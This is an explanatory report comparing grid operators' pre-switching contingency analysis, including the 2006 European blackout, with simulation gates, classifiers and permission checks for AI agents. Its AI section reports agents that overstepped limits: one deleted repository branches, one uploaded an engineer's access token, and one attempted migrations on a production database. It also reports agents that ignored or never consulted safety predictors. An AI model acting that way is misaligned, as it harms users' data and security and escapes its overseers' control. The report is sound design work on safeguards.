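# Simulating an action before allowing it: power-grid practice and AI agents

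## What does it mean to gate an action on a simulation of its consequences?

A simulation gate estimates what a proposed action would do and allows the action only if the estimated result passes a safety test. Power-grid operators have long worked in much this way. Before they take a power line out of service, they simulate the change on a computer model of the network and check whether it would cause problems. Developers of AI agents are now building similar checks between a language model and the databases, files or machinery it can affect.

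### Power lines and the N-1 rule

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to the places that use it, over lines that meet at substations. Alternating current spreads over every available path, so operators can't send power down a chosen line. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the flow divides in inverse proportion to each path's impedance, which is its opposition to the current. If two parallel lines carry 300 megawatts between them and one has twice the impedance of the other, it carries 100 megawatts and the other carries 200. Operators can change how much each generator produces, and they can connect or disconnect equipment using circuit breakers, the heavy switches in the substations. Opening a breaker removes a path, and the power that used it moves to the remaining lines almost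 at once.

Current heats those lines, which makes the metal stretch and the line sag. If a line sags too close to a tree, it short-circuits. So each line has a rating, the most it may carry, and usually a second, higher rating for emergencies. Automatic devices called protective relays disconnect equipment that exceeds its limits. The flow then shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes this chain as a route to a regional blackout.

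Equipment also fails without warning, so it is not enough for the grid to be within its limits now. Operators want N-1 security, which means the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call such a loss a contingency. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines a grid as being in its "normal state" only if it is within limits now and would also be within limits after any contingency on a written list, counting the corrective steps available to the operator. These lists can be long. Anderson and colleagues give a figure of more than 9,000 cases for the western North American grid.

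Their report gives an example from a training model. Three lines run in parallel. One is already out, and the other two are each at about 70% of their limit. An operator can work out in their head that if one of those two fails, the other would be at about 140%. The computer simulation put it at 134.8%, presumably because some of the power flows along other routes.

### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

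In this report, an AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request, for instance to run a shell command, query a database or open a breaker. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model produces the request, other code executes it, and the result goes back to the model. Any check on the agent's actions can run between the request and its execution.

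Incidents with AI agents already show the need for such a gate. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some entries from the company's internal incident log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to the model being overeager and taking initiative that the user had not intended.

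A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a command can run without affecting the real one. People use the word for two different things. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines the agent, which does its actual work inside it, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A simulation gate uses a sandbox to test a command. It runs the command on a copy and inspects what changed before the command runs for real.

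### The gate written out

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, sets the idea down compactly for a prototype that checks grid commands proposed by a language model. Let x be the state estimate, the best available picture of the system as it is now. Let a be the proposed action. A transition model f turns the two into a predicted next state, f(x, a). Let S be the safe set, the collection of states that the gate will accept. The rule is then:

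release a only if f(x, a) ∈ S

In the prototype, f is a simplified power flow calculation that ignores voltage and works out the flow on each line from generation, demand and the network's connections. S contains the states in which the network is connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and any deliberate disconnection of customers stays within a set limit. The prototype also requires the command to be well formed. When a command fails, the software blocks it, returns a list of the violated limits, and passes the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

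N-1 security makes the rule stricter. If C is the list of contingencies, the gate must also predict the state after the action and then a failure c:

release a only if f(x, a) ∈ S, and f(x, a, c) ∈ S for every c in C

A made-up example shows the difference between the simple gate and the N-1 gate. Three identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, join two substations and together carry 180 megawatts, or 60 each. A crew wants to take one out for repair. The other two would then carry 90 megawatts each, which is within their rating, so the simple gate allows the switching. The N-1 gate blocks it because losing one more line would put all 180 megawatts on the last. Operators generally judge flows after a contingency against the emergency rating, so S is somewhat wider there, but 180 megawatts would still exceed an emergency rating of 120. At night, when the three lines carry a total of 90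 megawatts, the same request passes both tests, so the result depends on the state of the grid as well as the action.

Rafy applies the simple rule to one action at a time. A gate's horizon is the number of steps ahead it predicts, and a one-step horizon does not cover sequences of commands that are harmless individually but harmful together.

A gate can make an unsafe approval, which lets a dangerous action through, or a false block, which stops a safe one. Shrinking S, for example by treating every line as if its rating were a tenth lower, reduces unsafe approvals but increases false blocks.

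### Where a gate can fail

Rafy proves a guarantee for the simple gate. Suppose that every request passes through it, that the equipment executes only released commands, and that f exactly predicts the quantities that S depends on. Then no released command takes the system outside S. The proof takes a few lines, since release means that f(x, a) is in S, and by assumption f(x, a) is what happens. All of the difficulty is therefore in the assumptions. An exact prediction needs an accurate x as well as an accurate f. And the theorem concerns only the limits that somebody wrote into S, so it is no help with a limit they forgot. That leaves four parts that can go wrong:

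- The state estimate can be missing or out of date. On the day of the 2003 blackout, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the state estimator at MISO, the body coordinating reliability for the Ohio utility where the trouble began, could not assess the system for most of the three hours before 15:34.
- The transition model can leave out something that matters. Routine contingency studies calculate only the settled state after a failure, and Anderson and colleagues point out that the grid may never reach it, because losing a large generator can set off swings that split the system apart.
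- The safe set can have its boundary in the wrong place. When Rafy made the true line ratings 20% lower than the ones in the model, the gate approved 30% of the unsafe actions.
- Enforcement can have a way round it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and a simulation gate behind the same switch would be skipped too.

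Enforcement also has to cover cases where the simulation produces no answer. Anderson and colleagues describe control rooms where operators treat a contingency that the software cannot solve as a possible voltage collapse, and usually call an engineer to find out whether the fault is in the model or in the grid. A gate that allowed actions whenever the calculation failed would stop providing protection just when the system is under the most strain.

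### Permission rules, classifiers, monitoring and undo

A permission rule, one of several related safeguards, decides by the type of action or by what has happened beforehand, and predicts nothing. Claude Code, for example, always allows a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as file reads. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a stricter rule, which blocked every tool call that writes data until a verification step had succeeded. None of 467 write calls got through early, against 4.3% without the rule, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. When someone can state the condition in advance, a rule like this is probably better than a simulation because it is simpler and doesn't rely on a prediction that could be wrong. But it cannot handle the three power lines, where the right answer depends on how much power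 is flowing at the time.

Classifiers come closer to simulation. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, and blocks the calls it judges dangerous before they run. The model is instructed to weigh a command's real-world impact as well as its wording. It is loosely predicting consequences, but it doesn't compute a resulting state that could be compared with a limit. The distinction is becoming less clear, because Anthropic now gives the classifier the code repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, which amounts to a small state estimate.

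A simulation would not necessarily catch the actions that a classifier misses. On 52 real overeager actions, Anthropic found that the classifier let 17% through, which is only about nine cases. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Rehearsing the action in a sandbox would have confirmed that the branch would be deleted, which was already clear. Checking the resulting state can't establish whether the user wanted the branch deleted, unless somebody finds a way to write the user's wishes into S.

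Monitoring an action after it has happened is easier than judging it beforehand because the outcome is visible, but it is too late to prevent the action. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of checks on AI agents that carry out security attacks, distinguishes this from judging before execution, when the judge has only the steps so far and the proposed call.

Relying on undo means allowing an action and reversing it if it turns out badly. Auto mode lets an agent edit files within its own project without consulting the classifier, because developers can review the edits in version control, which keeps the earlier versions. This is sensible for source code, but undo can't take back an access token that has already reached a stranger, and restoring power after a blackout doesn't undo the hours people spent without it. Simulation is worthwhile mainly for actions like these, which can't be reversed from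 a saved copy.

### Veto and advice

Even an accurate forecast doesn't gate an action if the agent is free to ignore it. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that is about to click "Purchase" and first has a model imagine the page that would follow. If that page shows an unintended charge, the agent can revise its plan, but it can still click.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, built both arrangements to compare them. Each uses a world model, here a language model that predicts what an action will do. In the "Prediction-Informed" version, the agent may consult the predictor and weigh its forecast with other information. In the "Prediction-Constrained" version, the predictor checks every eligible action. A blocked action does not run, and a revised one needs a new check. Their example is a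 draft summary report that still contains private identifiers. In the first version, the agent may publish the draft despite a warning, or never consult the predictor. In the second, the predictor blocks the draft, and a redacted version must pass its own check before the agent can publish it.

Agents often never consult the predictor. Zhao and colleagues tested four language models on digital office tasks and found that the agent consulted it at least once in only 25% to 47% of runs. On simulated household tasks, the highest rate was 16%, and GPT-5.6-Terra never used the predictor.

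An agent can be required to run a simulation and still be free to ignore the result. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests driving agents in a simulated city, includes a design called SimAct that requires the agent to simulate before it first acts and again after any deviation from the plan. The environment simulates up to four candidate plans through to the end of the day and recommends the cheapest one that gets everything done. The agent may override the recommendation. SimAct blocks it only from giving up while some simulated plan still completes the day.

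Both arrangements exist on the grid. In Europe, regional coordinators issue recommendations, and the European Commission leaves each grid operator to decide whether to follow them. In North America, a reliability coordinator, which oversees several operators across a region, can deny or delay a planned outage that would endanger the grid. A person holds that veto. The software lists violations, and people bound by rules act on the list, mostly by talking to one another. Rafy's prototype puts the veto in code. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, and a command that fails the test is blocked unless someone else steps in. A command that passes goes straight through without review by an operator, who might have noticed a wrong line rating in the model.

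## How do grid operators test a switching action before they carry it out?

Control rooms simulate the grid in two ways. In real-time contingency analysis, software uses the grid's current state to calculate, every few minutes, what would happen if each important piece of equipment failed. When someone wants to take a line out of service, an operator or engineer makes the change in a copy of the same model and runs the calculation again. Only the second study tests an action, but it uses nearly all the same tools as the first.

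### From meter readings to a base case

Even a small or mid-sized control room collects thousands of measurements every few seconds, according to Anderson and colleagues. These include line flows, voltages and whether each breaker is open or closed. Some measurements are missing or wrong, and the readings are never quite consistent.

A state estimator reconciles them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's mandatory grid standards, and NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) defines the estimator as an application that calculates the voltage at every bus from measurements and a network model. A bus is a connection point inside a substation. The usual method is least squares, in which the program looks for the state x that minimizes

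Σ (z_m − h_m(x))² / σ_m²

Here z_m is the reading of meter m, h_m(x) is the reading it should give if the grid is in state x, and σ_m is the meter's typical error.

Suppose three identical lines join two substations. Their meters read 50, 51 and 70 megawatts, and a fourth meter measures a total of 150. Because the lines are identical, they must carry the same flow. If all four meters get equal weight, the best fit is 51.75 megawatts per line. The third meter is then off by about 18 megawatts, and the others by about 5 at most. The program rejects the third reading, fits the rest again and gets 50.1 megawatts per line.

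This only works if there are more measurements than the calculation needs. PJM (2026), which runs the transmission grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and midwestern United States, calls a piece of equipment "observable" only if its telemetry is good enough to calculate the voltage or flow there. The estimator outputs a complete and consistent set of voltages and flows, called the base case. This is the x in the gate's rule.

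### One power flow for each contingency

Next, operators list the failures to simulate. Anderson and colleagues report that in practice the list covers equipment above 99 kilovolts and generators of at least 50 megawatts, plus double failures that could plausibly have one cause, such as the loss of two lines on the same tower. PJM normally leaves out the failure of a single circuit breaker because it is very unlikely, but considers simultaneous failures in severe weather. The European Commission requires grid operators to add an "exceptional" contingency when weather or operating conditions make it much more likely. The list therefore depends on judgment about what is likely, and it can change from day to day.

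The software removes each item in turn from the base case, solves a power flow, compares the result with the limits and puts the item back. With 9,000 cases and a run every five minutes, a single processor would have about 33 milliseconds per case, so fast approximations matter.

The commonest is the DC approximation. The name comes from its resemblance to the equations for a direct-current circuit, though the grid it describes still carries alternating current. The voltage at each bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the phase angle θ measures how far that cycle runs ahead of the cycle at a reference bus. Power flows from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind. On a line with no resistance, the flow from bus i to bus j is V_i·V_j·sin(θ_i − θ_j)/x_ij, where V is the size of the voltage and x_ij is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance (and nothing to do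 with the state x). The approximation sets every voltage to its nominal value, which engineers write as 1, and replaces the sine with the angle itself:

f_ij = (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

At every bus, generation minus demand must equal the sum of the flows leaving it, which gives one linear equation per bus. The computer solves these equations for the angles, then uses the angles to calculate the flows. Replacing the sine with the angle itself introduces little error when angles are small, about 0.5% at 10 degrees and 5% at 30.

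The three lines in the earlier example each have a reactance of 0.1 and together carry 150 megawatts. In units of 100 megawatts, each line carries 0.5, so the angle between the two ends is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. With one line open, the other two carry 0.75 each and the angle grows to 0.075. With only one line left, the angle is 0.15. The total flow stays the same when lines are opened because the generators and customers at either end haven't changed, so the angle widens until the remaining lines carry all of it.

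Line outage distribution factors, or LODFs, avoid solving the equations again for every case. (Anderson and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "load outage", but it is a line that goes out.) LODF_lk is the fraction of line k's flow that moves to line l when k is lost:

f_l' = f_l + LODF_lk · f_k

The factor comes from the same linear model. When extra power is sent from one end of line k to the other, a share p_l of it travels over line l and a share p_k travels over k itself. Then LODF_lk = p_l / (1 − p_k). With three identical lines, each share is a third, so the factor is a half. Losing one line leaves 50 + ½ · 50 = 75 megawatts on each of the others, as before. If k is the only path between its two ends, losing it splits the network in two. In that case p_k is 1, and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

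These factors hold only for one layout of the network. Once one of the three lines is open, the shares become a half each and the factor becomes 1. Suppose each line is rated for 80 megawatts, one is already out, and the other two carry 50 each. A study using the correct factor would show that losing another line puts 100 megawatts on the last one. A study using the old factor would show only 75 and miss the overload. NERC's guidance allows a small operator to do its regular assessment with distribution factors and no network model, but the operator must have procedures for updating the factors as conditions change. Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues found that few, if any, had reached control rooms, because the network's layout changes too often to build valid training data.

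A full AC power flow drops these simplifications. It solves for the size of each voltage as well as its angle, and it includes reactive power, which moves back and forth each cycle between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without delivering energy. Reactive power still uses some of a line's capacity, so engineers state ratings in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which combine real power in megawatts (MW) and reactive power in megavars (Mvar) as √(MW² + Mvar²). A line rated at 80 MVA that carries 75 MW passes a DC study, but if it also carries 30 Mvar, the total is 80.8 MVA and the line is overloaded.

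Heavily loaded lines also absorb more reactive power. In the example, the three lines together absorb roughly 7.5 Mvar, but a single line carrying all 150 megawatts would absorb about 22.5 Mvar. If nearby generators can't supply the extra reactive power, the voltage sags. A DC study would not show the sag because it fixes every voltage at 1 per unit.

The AC equations aren't linear, so the computer solves them by trial and correction. In the Newton-Raphson method, it guesses the voltages, calculates how far the resulting power at each bus is from what it should be, adjusts the guess and repeats until the mismatch is small enough. This is slower than solving linear equations, and sometimes the calculation never reaches a solution.

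### Sorting the results and acting on them

The software then sorts the contingencies. In the scheme Anderson and colleagues describe, a contingency is "Harmful" if it would push any equipment above 100% of its rating or any voltage outside its limits, and "Potentially Harmful" once loading reaches 95%. Separate classes cover cases the software could not solve, or solved only in part, and cases that would trigger a remedial action scheme. Such a scheme is automatic equipment that responds to a particular event, for instance by tripping a generator.

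A line can carry more when the air cools it, so PJM has equipment owners supply ratings for each 5°F band of air temperature, by day and by night. Each set contains a normal rating, long-term and short-term emergency ratings, and a "load dump" rating above those. How quickly operators must act depends on which rating is exceeded and whether the overload is happening now or only in the simulation. The table gives PJM's default policy, in which the two emergency ratings are equal.

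| Rating exceeded | Actual flow, now | Simulated flow, after a contingency |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct within 15 minutes, without disconnecting customers | Keep watching, and take actions that cost nothing |
| Emergency | Correct within 15 minutes, disconnecting customers if necessary | Correct within 30 minutes, without disconnecting customers |
| Load dump | Correct within 5 minutes, disconnecting customers if necessary | Correct within 30 minutes, disconnecting customers if the analysis points to a cascade |

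If the grid fails an N-1 test in real time, it may stay in the state that the simulation rejected for up to half an hour while operators fix the problem. This makes sense because nobody can pause the grid. A storm can take down a line without anyone's approval, and the grid then has to keep running in the resulting state.

Operators first try free remedies, such as switching equipment that raises or lowers voltage, changing the voltage settings of generators, or switching lines in or out. They then try remedies that cost money, mainly changing which generators run and how much power they produce. Disconnecting customers is the last resort. Anderson and colleagues describe the usual sequence: find the cause, choose a remedy, test it against the present state of the grid, test it against the other contingencies, and submit it to the reliability coordinator for review and approval. The second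 test is needed because opening a line can relieve one overload but lead to another.

### Trying the action on a snapshot

The test for a planned switching action is a what-if study. The operator saves a snapshot of the estimated state of the whole grid and loads it into a study tool that has no connection to the equipment. They open the relevant breakers in the copy and solve the power flow. If the result is within limits, they run the contingency list on the altered grid. Anderson and colleagues say operators may do this if they have enough time and a suitable tool.

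Suppose a crew wants to work on one of the three lines, each rated at 80 megawatts, while they carry 150 between them. Using the DC approximation and treating 80 megawatts as the limit in every case, the study gives these flows on each line still in service:

| Total transfer | All three lines in | One line opened | One opened, a second lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 50 MW (63%) | 75 MW (94%) | 150 MW (188%) |
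| 80 MW | 27 MW (33%) | 40 MW (50%) | 80 MW (100%) |

With 150-megawatt lines, the grid is N-1 secure before the switching action, but deliberately opening a line uses up the margin meant for an accidental outage. As with the 100-megawatt lines earlier, the action passes the simple test but fails the N-1 test, this time with the last line at 188% of its rating.

Opening the line is acceptable only if the transfer first drops to 80 megawatts. An operator could raise generation by 70 megawatts at the receiving end and lower it by the same amount at the sending end, or wait until demand is low enough. If the crew opens the line before the generators adjust, the grid is insecure until they do.

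Even at 80 megawatts, the software would flag the case as potentially harmful, because the last line would be at exactly 100%. The transfer would have to be under 76 megawatts to bring the line below the 95% mark. If the line also had an emergency rating of 100 megawatts, though, operators might accept a transfer of up to 100, provided they could bring the flow down in time. European rules explicitly allow a temporary overload after a contingency if the operator has already prepared a remedy that fits within the time allowed.

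The European Commission also exempts operators from the N-1 rule "during switching sequences". A job may involve several breakers, and the grid can be briefly weaker partway through than at the start or end. The exemption means these intermediate states don't have to pass the N-1 test, a gap that is tolerable when the sequence is short and trained people are watching it.

### Studying tomorrow's outages

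Most maintenance outages are requested before the day they begin. NERC's *Outage Coordination* requires every reliability coordinator to run a process for coordinating generator and transmission outages from the next day to about a year ahead. The process must include ways to evaluate the effect of outages across the region and resolve conflicts between them. For example, two lines owned by different companies may each be safe to take out of service alone but not together.

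The day before a planned outage, the transmission operator and the reliability coordinator run a contingency analysis with the outage in the model. If it shows an overload or a voltage problem, they reschedule the outage or change the next day's generation plan, according to Anderson and colleagues. From 2028, AESO's *Reliability Coordinator Operational Analyses and Real-time Assessments*, the Alberta grid operator's version of a NERC standard, will require an analysis of whether the next day's planned operations would exceed the grid's limits.

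A day-ahead study starts from forecasts of demand, generation and exchanges with neighboring grids, because there is no state estimate for a state that doesn't exist yet. *Look Ahead Forecasting*, by Moore, Sulte and colleagues, describes a commercial tool from the equipment maker GE Vernova that runs such studies for the next 24 hours, in steps of 30 minutes or more. For each step, the tool loads the forecast, solves a power flow, runs the full contingency list and stores the violations. It can repeat the study at the end of every hour. Operators can pick a line and a contingency and see how the line's loading would change over the day.

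The tool forecasts conditions but doesn't approve or reject a particular switching action. If the model includes the planned outage, though, a run like this can show problems that a single snapshot would miss. Suppose the crew needs its line out of service from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and the transfer will be 70 megawatts in the morning and 95 in the evening. A snapshot study for 8 a.m. would pass. The evening hours would fail because losing a second line would put 95 megawatts on a line rated at 80, and by then the crew may have taken the first line apart.

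Operators can also withdraw approval when the forecast changes. Before a violent windstorm hit Ohio in June 2022, the reliability coordinator canceled 22 planned maintenance outages to strengthen the grid, according to Anderson and colleagues. During the storm, after several lines had tripped, operators simulated the loss of five grid elements and disconnected 500 megawatts of demand in advance to prevent cascading failures.

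### What the rules require

In North America, NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires each transmission operator to ensure that a Real-time Assessment is done at least every 30 minutes. The assessment must cover present conditions and conditions after potential contingencies. If an assessment shows that a limit is exceeded, the operator must start carrying out a plan to correct the problem. NERC's 2017 guidance gives the same interval for reliability coordinators.

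Most utilities run the analysis every five minutes. Anderson and colleagues explain that if a run fails, this leaves time to repair the model and try again before the half hour is up. Their 2024 report cites versions of two standards that are now out of date, TOP-001-5 and IRO-008-2. Their successors, TOP-001-6 and IRO-008-3, have been in force in Ontario since April 2024, according to *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), a list kept by the province's grid operator, IESO. TOP-001-6 keeps the 30-minute interval for transmission operators.

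A European Commission regulation sets a shorter interval, requiring operators to run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes and simulate every contingency on their list. They must also tell neighboring operators well in advance about planned changes to lines on those neighbors' contingency lists. If the security analysis tools are unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the grid is officially in an "emergency state", even if every line is within its limits. The regulation is still in force, with a consolidated text from March 2021.

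Neither interval requires operators to simulate a switching action before they carry it out. An operator could complete an assessment at noon, open a line at 12:05 and complete the next assessment at 12:30, and still satisfy the timing rule. Operators test actions beforehand as part of the outage process.

### What actually stops an unsafe action

Operators mostly use contingency analysis as advice. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, describes a Real-time Assessment in *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) as a human assessment of the results from the contingency analysis and the state estimator.

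What stops the job is procedure. PJM's works like this:

1. The owner of the line submits an outage request, and PJM studies it. PJM approves requests that arrive on time and don't jeopardize reliability. A late request must also avoid causing congestion, which is when limits on the lines force more expensive generators to run.
2. PJM reports whether it has approved or denied the request by 2 p.m. two days before the outage is due to start.
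3. Half an hour before switching, the owner must ask PJM's dispatcher for final approval. If the switching isn't finished within 30 minutes of that approval, the owner has to report the delay.
4. If violations appear after the line is out, in the actual flows or in the contingency analysis, the dispatcher orders the line back into service until conditions allow the work to continue.
5. When the work is done, the owner needs approval again to reconnect the line.

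Step 4 is needed because the earlier steps can miss problems. It is an imperfect kind of rollback, since a crew may have to clear the site and reassemble the equipment before anyone can energize the line.

PJM's power to refuse an outage is limited. If conditions change and PJM thinks an outage should be rescheduled, it tells the equipment's owner the estimated effects, and the owner decides whether to postpone or go ahead. If the owner goes ahead, PJM adjusts the grid's limits and takes any other steps needed to keep the system secure. PJM also leaves owners to study some lower-voltage equipment themselves, where a mistake would spread less far, but they must warn PJM of any problem before switching.

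These procedures rely on the authority to give orders. Transmission operators must comply with the reliability coordinator's directives and can themselves instruct generators and local distribution companies. NERC lets those companies decline an instruction only if following it is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

PJM has another safeguard against a faulty model. Before changing generation to relieve a predicted overload, its dispatchers compare their contingency results with the line owner's separate analysis. If the two disagree, PJM operates to the more conservative result until someone explains the difference. Staff try to resolve the disagreement within an hour and correct the models within 24 hours. A disagreement therefore tends to block a safe action rather than allow an unsafe one, which is the less harmful mistake on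 a power grid.

Interlocks are the only part of the arrangement that physically prevents a switch from moving. A substation contains circuit breakers, which can interrupt a heavy current, and disconnectors, which can't. Opening a disconnector under load draws an arc that can destroy it and kill anyone nearby. A mechanical or electrical interlock keeps the disconnector from moving until the breaker in series with it is open. Another interlock protects the earthing switch, which grounds a line so that people can work on it safely, by keeping it from closing while the line is still connected.

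A synchronism-check relay does something similar when a breaker closes. It measures the voltages on both sides and blocks closing if their phase angles are too far apart, because joining them would send a surge of power through the line. In the three-line example, the angle across the open line is only about 4 degrees, but it can be much larger on a long, heavily loaded path. PJM notes that the permitted angle varies by station in one utility's territory.

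Interlocks use a few local switch positions and measurements, with no model of the wider grid. They would let the crew in the example open its line at 150 megawatts, as long as it opened the breaker before the disconnectors. They can't detect that the next failure would load the one remaining line to 188%, so preventing that overload depends on the study and on a dispatcher who refuses the request.

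## What happens when the check is skipped or out of date?

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a power line so a cruise ship could pass under it. About half an hour later, the grid of continental Europe split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. UCTE, the association of the continent's grid operators, ruled out extreme weather and technical failure in its *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. E.ON Netz was a member of UCTE, and the investigators relied on data the operators supplied. Three energy regulators also published findings, and they agree with UCTE on the main point, that E.ON Netz did not calculate whether the grid would be N-1 secure with the line open.

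### A line over the river Ems

The Conneforde-Diele power line carries two 380-kilovolt circuits across the river Ems, between a shipyard and the North Sea. Tall ships can't safely pass under it while it is live. E.ON had switched it off for ships 14 times since 1995, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht über die Systemstörung im deutschen und europäischen Verbundsystem* (2007). In September 2006 the shipyard asked for another outage, at 1 a.m. on 5 November.

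E.ON prepared this outage with some care. It studied the outage using standard planning data, found no N-1 violation, and gave provisional approval on 27 October. Nobody yet had generation and demand figures for the night of the outage, so final approval depended on a new analysis immediately before switching. Two neighboring operators, RWE in western Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, tested their own grids and found them heavily loaded but secure. E.ON and TenneT agreed to cut the trading capacity across their border by 350 megawatts from midnight to 6 a.m. TenneT later cut the capacity from RWE by another 159 megawatts for the same hours because of the wind forecast.

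Around noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to bring the outage forward by three hours, to 10 p.m. on 4 November. E.ON agreed. Its staff expected more demand and less wind at the earlier hour, so less power would be crossing Germany from east to west. This was a reasonable guess, but Bundesnetzagentur found no calculation behind it. (UCTE's report is inconsistent here. Its chronology mentions a "new analysis", while its chapter on causes describes only an empirical evaluation.)

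E.ON told RWE and TenneT about the new time only at about 7 p.m. on 4 November. The forecast file it had sent to other operators the evening before still showed the line in service. The trading cuts stayed at their original hours, so they would begin two hours after the line was now due to be switched off. UCTE says the auction rules no longer allowed a new cut when the shipyard called. Bundesnetzagentur is less sure, and thinks TenneT might have reduced the flows if E.ON had told it sooner.

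### What E.ON calculated and what it assumed

| When | Question | How the operators answered it |
|---|---|---|
| By 27 October or soon after | Will the grid be secure with the line open at 1 a.m. on 5 November? | E.ON, RWE and TenneT each studied their own grid |
| 3 November | Will it be secure at 10 p.m. on 4 November instead? | E.ON used judgment |
| 4 November, 21:29 | With the line open, are all flows within limits? | E.ON ran a power flow on current data and found no violation |
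| 4 November, about 21:30 | Would the grid then survive another failure? | E.ON used judgment; RWE ran an N-1 analysis of its own grid |
| 4 November, 22:10 | Will closing a bus coupler relieve the overloaded line? | E.ON used judgment |

The calculation at 21:29 was the simple gate, run on a fresh state estimate. E.ON skipped the N-1 test, the same test that the 150-megawatt switching fails in the three-line example.

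RWE's result was correct, but its check covered only failures in its own grid and on its connections to neighbors, not failures inside E.ON's grid. UCTE rules did not specify how far into a neighbor's network an operator had to look. RWE and TenneT both consented to the switching because their own grids would be secure, but nobody had tested whether E.ON's would be.

UCTE's investigators later ran the missing calculation on a snapshot of the grid from 21:30. They found that the grid became insecure as soon as the line across the Ems was switched off. If either of two other lines had then failed, the current on the line between E.ON's Landesbergen substation and RWE's Wehrendorf substation would have exceeded 2,100 amperes, and RWE's relays would have disconnected that line at once.

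Bundesnetzagentur concludes that an N-1 calculation would have revealed this. That is probably right, since the simulated current also exceeded E.ON's own 2,000-ampere alarm threshold. But E.ON's dispatchers did not know RWE's relay setting. The relay at their end would trip only at 3,000 amperes, and company rules allowed a temporary overload of 25%, so they might have seen the result and decided to tolerate the overload for a while.

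### Half an hour of warnings

E.ON opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39, about 20 minutes ahead of even the revised schedule. Alarms came in immediately from the two lines whose loss would have overloaded Landesbergen-Wehrendorf. The staff relied on the 25% rule and did nothing. At 21:41, when Landesbergen-Wehrendorf was carrying about 1,780 amperes, RWE told them by phone that its safety limit on the line was about 1,800.

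*The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), by the European group of energy regulators (ERGEG), notes that E.ON still had enough time to reconnect the line over the river. E.ON could also have changed the output of nearby power plants, as it had in similar situations before. But it saw no immediate need, and German law required operators to try free measures, such as switching, before paying for changes in generation.

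Power flows then shifted around 22:00, when trades and generation schedules switch over on the hour. UCTE calls this shift normal for that time of night, but its *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* notes that E.ON's evaluation had not considered how conditions might change over the following hours. Shortly after 22:05, the current on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line rose by about 160 amperes within two or three minutes, to roughly 1,900, and RWE called to ask for urgent action.

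### The bus coupler

Lines in a substation connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and a bus coupler is a breaker that joins two of them. E.ON's dispatchers expected that joining the two separately operated busbars at Landesbergen would lower the current on the line to Wehrendorf by about 80 amperes. They closed the coupler at 22:10:11 without running a power flow calculation or consulting RWE, and the line tripped two seconds later. In UCTE's later simulation, closing the coupler raised the current by 67 amperes.

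The dispatchers had a rule of thumb that connecting a grid more tightly usually evens out the flows, according to E.ON's explanation, which ERGEG reports. But closing a coupler can either raise or lower the flow on a line. If the line to Wehrendorf is connected to the busbar with the lagging phase angle, closing the coupler brings extra power to that busbar, and some of it flows out over the line that the operator wanted to relieve. The effect that night depended on the phase angles, which a power flow calculation provides.

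The published figures don't fully explain the trip. An increase of 67 amperes from roughly 1,900 gives about 1,970, which is below the 2,100 needed for a trip. The current had probably kept rising in the last few minutes, and UCTE's recordings show that closing the coupler set off oscillations. A simulation would still have shown the dispatchers that closing the coupler would make the overload worse.

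Other lines overloaded in turn, and by 22:10:28 the European grid had split into three areas. The western area, from Portugal to parts of Germany and Croatia, suddenly lacked about 9,000 megawatts of imports. Its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Automatic equipment disconnected about 16,000 megawatts of demand. This was more than the missing imports because generators totaling 10,900 megawatts, many of them wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants, had also dropped out. Operators rejoined the three areas after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions everywhere in less than two hours.

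UCTE does not count the coupler as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure and a small change in flow could have started the cascade anyway. This fairly explains why Europe was at risk. It also means that a gate that only blocked the coupler might not have prevented the cascade, because the line was already above RWE's safety limit and it was too late to change the output of power plants.

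### Was it human error?

E.ON's in-house investigation found that "human error, as opposed to any technical malfunctions, was chiefly responsible", according to Modern Power Systems. E.ON added that the control center had not used every technical option for analyzing the situation because of time pressure.

Time pressure may explain E.ON's decision on the coupler, but it is a poor explanation for opening the line, because E.ON had known about the new time for more than 33 hours. ERGEG also doubts the company's claim that the flows changed suddenly and unforeseeably, since neither E.ON's own data nor other operators' reports support it.

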